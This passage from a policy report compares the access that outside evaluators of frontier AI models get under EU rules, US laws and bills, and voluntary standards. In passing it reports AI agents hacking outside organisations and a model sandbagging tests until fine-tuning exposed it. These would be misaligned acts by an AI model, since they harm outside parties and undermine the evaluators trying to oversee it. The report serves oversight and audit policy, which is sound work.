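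| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Deepest access named | Weights, hosting infrastructure and everything employees can use | Activations and gradients, "as appropriate" | The chain of thought |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Not named | Named | Named |
| Length | No figure | "Adequate", with 20 business days as an example | No figure |
| Computing power | The Commission can set a minimum speed | "Adequate", with no figure | Free access, with no figure |
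| Developer's records of the tests | The Commission can have logging disabled | No storage or analysis without permission | Use only for assessing and reducing risk |

### The power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. It can check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, even if it does not suspect a breach. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts might prompt such an investigation.

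Before requesting access, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million.

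Article 92 describes access only briefly, as being through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights, so a developer could have argued that the Commission had no right to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 10, 2026, makes that argument much harder.

### What an access decision contains

Under Article 2 of the Regulation, a decision demanding access must specify the deadline for providing it and the technical means, tools, components and conditions. The Commission may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much the model can process in a given time).

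Throughput matters a great deal in a long test. Suppose the Commission ran the imaginary hacking test from earlier with 50 million tokens per run instead of 5 million. With 100 tasks and eight runs of each, the test would need 40 billion tokens, which would take about 139 days at 200,000 tokens a minute. To finish in a week, the Commission would need roughly 4 million tokens a minute, and it could write that figure into its decision.

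The Regulation lists these forms of access that the Commission may request:

- access through an API
- "internal access", which the Regulation doesn't define
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model

The Commission's experts could use the weights to fine-tune the model or study its activations. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help them check which filters sit between the model and its users. The last item seems broad enough to cover experiments like the one on o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task, but the Regulation gives no examples.

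The Commission can also ask for all the access that the developer's employees have, and it can ask for more because the list of what it may request is open-ended. Several companies promised outside evaluators similar access in September 2026. Unlike breaking that promise, refusing the Commission can lead to a fine.

The access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so a developer could object to handing over weights for a test that needs only queries. The Regulation doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" allows the Commission to take a copy. Article 2 doesn't mention training data, internal test results or interviews with staff. The Commission can request documents through a separate procedure under Article 91.

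Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A slightly slow connection probably wouldn't break this rule, but a rate limit that stretched a one-week test to 139 days probably would. An automatic system that suspended the Commission's account for sending hacking prompts might also break it.

The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model on them. Logging stays on unless the Commission asks for it to be disabled, and the Commission must be able to justify the request.

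The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could affect many of the most experienced evaluators, who regularly work under such contracts, but the Regulation doesn't automatically exclude them. The developer can object to a particular expert.

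### Requests that the Commission did not adopt

The Commission's draft of March 2026 already provided for access to weights and hosting infrastructure, employee-level access, and the power to disable logging. In Uuk (2026), *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute welcomed these provisions and asked for seven improvements, two of which concerned the length of evaluations and access to versions of the model without safeguards.

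Uuk wanted evaluation periods to match the model's complexity and risk, with longer periods for models with systemic risk or when the appointed experts needed more time. He also asked for an explicit power to extend an evaluation. The final Regulation has neither provision. The deadline in an access decision is the date by which the developer must provide access, and does not determine how long the access lasts. A developer can ask to extend that deadline, but the Regulation has no corresponding rule for experts who run out of time. The length of access is therefore left to the Commission, which can still set a long period as one of the conditions of access.

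Uuk also asked the Commission to state that its powers cover both the model with its safeguards and a version from before the developer added them, but the final text mentions neither version.

The Commission could probably get an unsafeguarded version anyway. If employees use a helpful-only model, employee-level access would include it. If no such version exists, experts with the weights could try fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals. But the developer could dispute whether either step was appropriate to the evaluation, and an explicit rule would have made that harder.

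The final Regulation addressed some of Uuk's concerns about independence. He had objected that the draft didn't require experts to declare conflicts of interest, and the final version requires every expert to do so. It also lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt, although Uuk wanted dismissal to be mandatory.

Another request was that the Commission publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation. The Regulation creates a strong duty to give access, but it doesn't require this summary or a public statement of what access the experts had.

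### What the Code promises to auditors

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, describes one way for developers to meet the AI Act's obligations on systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

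Appendix 3.4 of the chapter lists what a developer must provide to the teams that evaluate its models. Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to independent external evaluators:

| Resource | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Access | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, raw outputs such as output probabilities, and the chain of thought; also the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists |
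| Information | The model's specifications and standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method |
| Time | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the evaluation |
| Computing power | An adequate budget for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs |
| Staff and engineering | Adequate staffing, and engineering support to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores |

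For staffing, a developer may rely on the external evaluator's own assurance that it has enough people.

The list covers much of the access described as useful in earlier sections, but it doesn't name fine-tuning. Appendix 3.2 partly fills the gap by requiring evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and it gives fine-tuning as an example. An auditor who can't fine-tune a model could therefore argue that their access is too shallow for the evaluation the Code requires, though the developer could reply that fine-tuning is only an example.

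The Code gives 20 business days or more only as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. A developer that allows 12 days doesn't automatically breach the Code, but it would need a good reason. For a new method, even 20 days may be too short. The Code doesn't specify whether the auditor must have the model for the whole period, or whether time spent designing tests before the model arrives counts towards it.

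The Code forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of pre-release external tests without the evaluators' express permission. This protection is stricter than the Regulation's rule on logging because it applies unless the evaluator waives it. After release, developers may store and analyse evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but they may not train on the test data without permission.

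After release, the developer must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the Code doesn't require the developer to give these evaluators activations or gradients, and the model is already on the market by the time they get access.

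### When a developer can skip the external evaluation

The Code lets a developer skip external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment under it. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model might therefore qualify, though a company's new flagship normally wouldn't.

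The other exemption applies when the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The search must start early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the 20 days for an evaluation. If the search fails, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This exemption could weaken the rule in practice. Few organisations can do this work, and one might turn down an offer that allowed too little time or access. The Code doesn't specify what terms the developer has to offer during the search, but the developer must explain to the AI Office why it had no external evaluator.

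The Code requires a full assessment, at a minimum, before a model goes on the market. During development, companies can use lighter tests that don't have to follow Appendix 3, so a model could be used internally for months before an external evaluator sees it.

### Reporting access to the AI Office

Developers that follow the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, its risks and the safeguards. The report must also describe the access and other resources that external evaluators received. Alternatively, the developer can arrange for the evaluators to send this information to the AI Office themselves, which would let them describe the conditions in their own words.

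The Model Report must also explain why the developer chose these evaluators and how their input affected the decision to release the model. It must include any available reports by the evaluators, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires.

The Code requires developers to report the auditor's access, but the public may see none of that information. Developers have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to mention the auditor's access.

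A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first. The interim report must explain the decision to release the model, but it doesn't have to describe the evaluators' access. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after a release that the evaluators had only a few days with the model.

The Code's reporting requirement also covers only what the developer provided. A report could truthfully list query access and 20 business days without mentioning that the developer had refused to allow fine-tuning or that the auditor ran out of tokens.

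### "Adequate" and the missing compute figure

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. It doesn't define "adequate", the Code's standard for access, computing power and staffing. The developer first decides what is adequate, and the AI Office can disagree when it checks compliance. An auditor who thinks the access is inadequate can refuse the job or complain, but the Code has no procedure for settling the dispute before release. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels as one attempt to make the term more precise.

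The AI Office has made more progress on defining who counts as an adequately qualified evaluator. In July 2026, it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the proposal received positive feedback along with some concerns, and that the AI Office's views may still change. A scoring system could help exclude weak evaluators, but it wouldn't specify what access developers should give to those who qualify.

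Neither the Code nor the Regulation gives a figure for computing power. A developer could allow the full 20 business days and still prevent a thorough test by setting a low rate limit.

The Code requires elicitation to at least match what relevant attackers could do, which gives auditors a standard for arguing about the token budget. A cap of 5 million tokens per run, for example, would be hard to defend if criminals could easily afford 50 million. The Code is more specific about attackers who might try to steal a model, describing them as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar figure for misuse would give auditors a firmer basis for requesting tokens, although it would need regular updates as prices fall.

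The AI Office is still asking experts about many of these details. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators have access similar to an employee's for an extended period. It asks what access evaluators should have and for how long, how to resolve disputes over the scope of an assessment, and whether evaluators should be able to publish what access they were granted and refused.

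### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24 and reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Cornelißen.

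The AI Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as well, after AI agents from both companies had hacked outside organisations during the summer. The two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered issues including security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

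The Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information under Article 91, not demands for access under Article 92. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. If the replies are insufficient, the Commission would have grounds to evaluate the models itself.

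ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 10 and was testing both. Cornelißen doesn't link this to an Article 92 decision, so the access isn't evidence that the Commission has used its power to compel it.

The first contested case may depend on which models the Act covers. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the new powers include evaluation before release, but the definition makes this doubtful for a model that only staff use. Lawyers have raised the same objection to the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the incidents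 could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand all the access employees have to a released model but would have no right to examine a newer model that only employees use.

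## What United States laws, bills and agreements require

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement doesn't begin until 2028. California and New York rely on what developers publish about themselves. Members of Congress have made three proposals that go further, but none is law. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an auditor by December 31, 2026.

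The table lists what each text requires. The two rows on the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, follow the July 2026 version. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised it, so the terms may have changed.

| Text | Must there be an outside auditor? | What must the auditor be given? | Must anyone report the access? | What if the developer refuses access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | "all materials reasonably necessary" | In part: "the nature of the information reviewed" | No specific penalty; up to $1 million for not having the required audit |
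| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Nothing | Only how far outside evaluators were involved | The developer breaks no rule |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes | "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information | In part, in almost the same words as Illinois | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Yes, continuously, for the largest developers | The same, unredacted and on request | Yes: "Any material limitation on scope, access, or information" | The verifier reports it to the Commerce Department |
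| White House accord | Yes, hired by December 31, 2026 | No published terms | No published terms | No legal penalty |

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), describes the annual audit as the Act's main advance on the California and New York laws. The audit rule applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

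The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's central section, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. Records and interviews will usually be more useful for this than access to the model.

The Act doesn't define the "materials" the auditor must receive, except that they include unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under it. Test results, decision records and logs clearly qualify, but employees don't, so an auditor who wants to question the person who approved a release may depend on the company's goodwill. The auditor could argue for interviews because the report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it empowers the senior staff responsible for them, and that is hard to judge from documents alone.

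Access to the model itself is less certain. The audit clause doesn't mention queries, fine-tuning or weights, and it sets no minimum for time or computing power. If a developer's framework promises to test every new model's hacking ability, an auditor might want to rerun part of that test on a helpful-only version. The auditor would have to argue that a model counts as "materials" and that rerunning the test is reasonably necessary. The developer could reply that the audit concerns whether it ran the test, not whether someone else would get the same score.

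Under the Act, giving an outsider access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. The developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report first, and can't use that requirement as a reason to refuse access.

Developers may also control how the auditor reads the material. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, they can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor work on their premises. The Act doesn't require these restrictions to be reasonable or proportionate. A developer could show an auditor 800 test transcripts in a locked room, forbid notes, and claim to have given full access.

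### What Illinois readers will learn

The auditor's report must describe the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed. This requires the auditor to disclose what they saw, but not what they requested and didn't get. An auditor could truthfully list "summaries of hacking tests" without disclosing that the developer withheld the transcripts, or that the auditor had two days to read the summaries.

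An auditor might still be able to disclose a refusal of access. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements of the Act's central section, which include giving the auditor access. An auditor who didn't receive necessary documents could therefore record the refusal as a breach. The Act doesn't say this explicitly, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may not want to be the first to do it.

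Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. It could remove the description of what the auditor saw if it could show that this was necessary to protect a trade secret.

State officials receive the redacted report too. By contrast, developers give the EU's AI Office an almost entirely unredacted Model Report. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them. But the audit clause gives officials no right to ask for one.

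The penalties are also weak on access. A developer that never has the audit done can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation, but the Act doesn't list withholding materials from the auditor as a violation. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials isn't the audit the Act requires, but only the attorney general can bring that case, and the auditor has no right to sue. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, compared with up to 3 per cent of turnover for refusing the European Commission access.

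### The argument over the Illinois audits

On May 13, before the audit clause passed, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois senate, complained that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify who may audit, what the audit should include and how developers can protect proprietary information. The final Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

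The amendments didn't satisfy TechNet, a technology trade group, whose representative Ninia Linero objected on May 20 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety compliance. The criticism is fair when a framework is vague. If a company promises only "suitable" safeguards, two competent auditors could disagree about whether it kept the promise. But the company writes its own framework and can make the promise more precise. The objection would be stronger if auditors had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

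Some people who favour outside assessment also worry about the reliability of the tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Better access wouldn't solve either problem, but it would make it easier for an auditor to notice a bad test.

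### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The summary must say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that none were. It can also name an evaluator without disclosing how long that evaluator had the model or what kind of access it received.

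As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups both laws with rules that have developers assess and disclose their own risks, and presents independent verification as what is new in Illinois.

California and New York both considered requiring outside audits. California's SB 1047 would have required them annually, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The state's legislators removed a third-party audit requirement from a later bill, SB 53, in September 2025, shortly before passing it. New York's original RAISE bill included an annual outside audit, but its sponsors dropped the requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

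*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The report calls the law a critical first step and says California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Two of the contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The law still provides little verification by outside auditors, because a company that publishes a claim about its tests doesn't have to let any of them check it.

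California has since begun regulating auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures enacted in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend a licensing scheme. These measures may determine who is competent to audit, and California's working groups could also address access.

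The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws, advised on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills. It argues that verifiers need access to a developer's "internal systems". The Illinois audit clause, which the Coalition praises as a foundation, provides access only to "materials".

### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed access terms of the American texts. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create two separate outside checks.

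The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It would apply to frontier developers that had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act, but the access clause is broader. The developer would have to give the auditor "timely access" to materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit. Access to personnel means the auditor could interview staff. "Systems" probably includes the model and the software that monitors it, although the bill doesn't define the word. The requirement that access be "timely" would help an auditor who received documents only the day before the deadline.

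The penalty is far heavier than in Illinois. A violation can cost up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation, so a developer that withheld necessary records for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

In this first check, as in Illinois, the developer may limit the auditor's note-taking and copying, and the auditor has to report only the nature of the information reviewed. The bill seems inconsistent about redactions. One clause requires the developer to send federal officials the redacted audit report, while another requires it to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

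The second check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess it continuously. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill ties adequacy to whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

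A company can follow a weak framework perfectly, so a verifier who has to judge adequacy needs to see more than a compliance auditor does. In the earlier example, the auditor in Illinois had trouble showing why the hacking test needed a rerun. A verifier could show this much more easily, because an unreliable test is a reason to doubt that the safeguards are adequate.

The bill gives verifiers better terms to match:

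- The developer must provide unredacted materials, along with the other kinds of access, on request.
- Security rules must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so a blanket ban on notes would be hard to defend.
- The verifier must describe any material limit on scope, access or information in its report.
- A senior official at the verifier must certify that the report leaves out nothing material.
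- The report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't edit it first.

The rule on material limitations is the strongest duty to report access in the American texts. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, it covers what the developer withheld as well as what it provided. The bill doesn't set how much computing power testers must get, but a rate limit that prevented a proper test would presumably count as a material limitation.

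Verifiers would also have a reason to insist on access. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out. A verifier that had accepted too little access would probably have missed the problem, and so couldn't use this defence.

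This second check might be slow to start, because the duty to retain a verifier begins no earlier than one year after the department licenses a verifier with capacity to take on the work. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

### Who supports the FRONTIER Act

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill's audit provisions, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind. OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, and its support for audits in general doesn't show that it would accept every access term.

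Groups that promote auditing also welcomed the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the model of independent verification organisations and lobbies for it, applauded the bill too. Fathom takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers, so its interest is in promoting a policy rather than selling a service. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), was less favourable.

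### Three proposals in December

By December 4, 2026, Congress had two alternatives to the FRONTIER Act: the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

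| Proposal | Who would test or verify | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards; testing also comes before internal use |

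Hashim and colleagues compare who would do the testing, but not what each tester would receive. A reader can partly infer from a regulator's powers what would happen if a company refused access. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a regulator could presumably withhold approval until a verifier had seen enough. For a company waiting to launch a major model, a delay of several weeks might matter much more than a $1 million fine.

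The SAFE AI draft would go furthest in placing government staff inside AI companies. Testing would come before internal deployment, so evaluators could examine a new model while only employees were using it, which the European Commission may have no right to do. Even inside a company, government evaluators could face limits on access like those on Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, unless the law forbids such limits.

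Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but criticise its timetable. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, after the Illinois audit duty had begun.

SAFE is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July FRONTIER Act, hasn't signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

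None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. The Illinois Act already allows the state to let a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's and meets some other conditions.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control:

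1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The auditor's job is therefore to assess controls. A thorough auditor might try to get a model past the company's monitoring, as METR's employee did at Anthropic, while a less ambitious one might read a description of the monitoring and interview the person who runs it. Either could claim to have complied with the accord.

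The accord creates no legal obligation. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted its terms similarly. The accord does state that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments that the White House published on December 3, with SpaceX listed where the September reports had xAI:

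| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

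None of these commitments covers the auditor's access to models, records or staff, or requires anyone to disclose what access the auditor had. Stan points out that they also set no date by which the auditor must finish. A company that signs a contract on December 31 keeps its promise even if the auditor hasn't started work.

The deadlines create another problem, because companies must hire an auditor to assess whether their controls work a month before they have to adopt minimum standards for those controls. Until then, the auditor would have to use some other standard or wait. The auditor could spend that month, January, negotiating access and planning tests, but the company would have little reason to concede much once the hiring deadline had passed.

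Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but sees a serious gap in it, because it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants evaluators to have enough evidence and be free to report bad news, and wants their reports to disclose what they left out.

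Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would bring work to firms like Schellman and might exclude small research groups that know more about models than about audit procedure. Desai acknowledges that neither kind of expertise qualifies someone to assess everything. The commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the call for accreditation. It has little bearing on the complaint that the accord leaves its main terms undefined, because anyone can check that complaint against the published commitments.

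Anthropic and OpenAI may not need to hire anyone new, because both already have agreements with outside evaluators. If those agreements count under the accord, each auditor will get whatever access the company had already agreed to give.

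## Voluntary standards and proposed levels of access

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer first decides what access is adequate, and the AI Office can disagree later. Evaluators, developers and government institutes have all published accounts of what an auditor needs. Few of these would help an auditor prove that a developer had given too little access, because they make the right amount depend on the test without specifying what each kind of test requires. The three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues are the most useful for that purpose. An auditor can check them item by item, although they leave out computing power.

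### The evaluators' standard

AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. Conrad Stosz of Transluce wrote it with 25 co-authors. Transluce's *Governance* page lists it as a standard and checklist published on December 4, 2025.

AEF-1, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They report that it also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's own test results and any known vulnerabilities. It recommends fine-tuning access if users can fine-tune the model.

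An auditor who had to assess a model's hacking ability through the public chatbot could argue that this access was not "sufficient". The developer could disagree, and as Charnock and colleagues point out, AEF-1 doesn't describe concretely when each form of access is necessary. The recommendation on fine-tuning is more definite, but it doesn't help with a closed model that may be sandbagging. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed Cedar after prompting had failed, and it would have done so even if no customer could fine-tune Cedar.

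SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It tests model versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. In its public reports, SecureBio discloses which versions it had and for how long. If it believes its access was insufficient, it says so there and explains how the shortfall probably affected its judgement of the risk.

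SecureBio has therefore committed to reporting any shortfalls in its access, which the EU's Code and the Illinois law don't clearly require. It decides for itself whether its access was sufficient, so it can report a shortfall without the developer's agreement. However, its account doesn't mention computing power or list poor access as a reason to turn down an assessment.

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal. They may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

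An evaluator may still hesitate to complain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 can't address how the prospect of future access influences current evaluations. In its invented example, an evaluator worries that he will lose a job offer and an invitation to the next evaluation if his report is anything short of glowing. Publicly stating that the company gave too little access could have the same consequences, even if the findings about the model were favourable.

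The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 goes further. It asks companies to help evaluators be open about the terms of an evaluation as well as their access, and to encourage evaluators to explain where their conclusions differ from those of company staff. An auditor could cite the letter when objecting to a contract that kept a refusal of access secret, but companies don't have to follow it.

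### The developers' guidance

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. It matches access to the type of assessment:

| Assessment | What the auditor does | Access that the report suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | A near-identical model, and full documentation from exact prompts to scoring rules |
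| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure the right thing | Test designs, the reasons for them, scoring rules and statistical methods |
| Holistic review | Checks the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion | Risk analyses, test evidence, and the thresholds used in the decision |
| Open-ended assessment | Applies its own tests | A representative model and existing documents "may be sufficient" |
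| Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | A model with representative safeguards, its known vulnerabilities, and the rules on what it may produce |

If a developer hired an auditor to replicate a test but withheld the prompts, the auditor could cite this table to show that it lacked something the industry's own report associates with replication. But the report describes current and emerging practice and does not set a standard. It also acknowledges that a near-identical model and full documentation are often hard to provide.

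The suggestion for open-ended assessments is hard to reconcile with the experiments on fine-tuning. The report says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", but treats it as optional. An auditor who tests only a representative model may be measuring only its refusals. Even with a helpful-only version, prompts may miss knowledge that fine-tuning would recover, as they did in the study by Che and colleagues.

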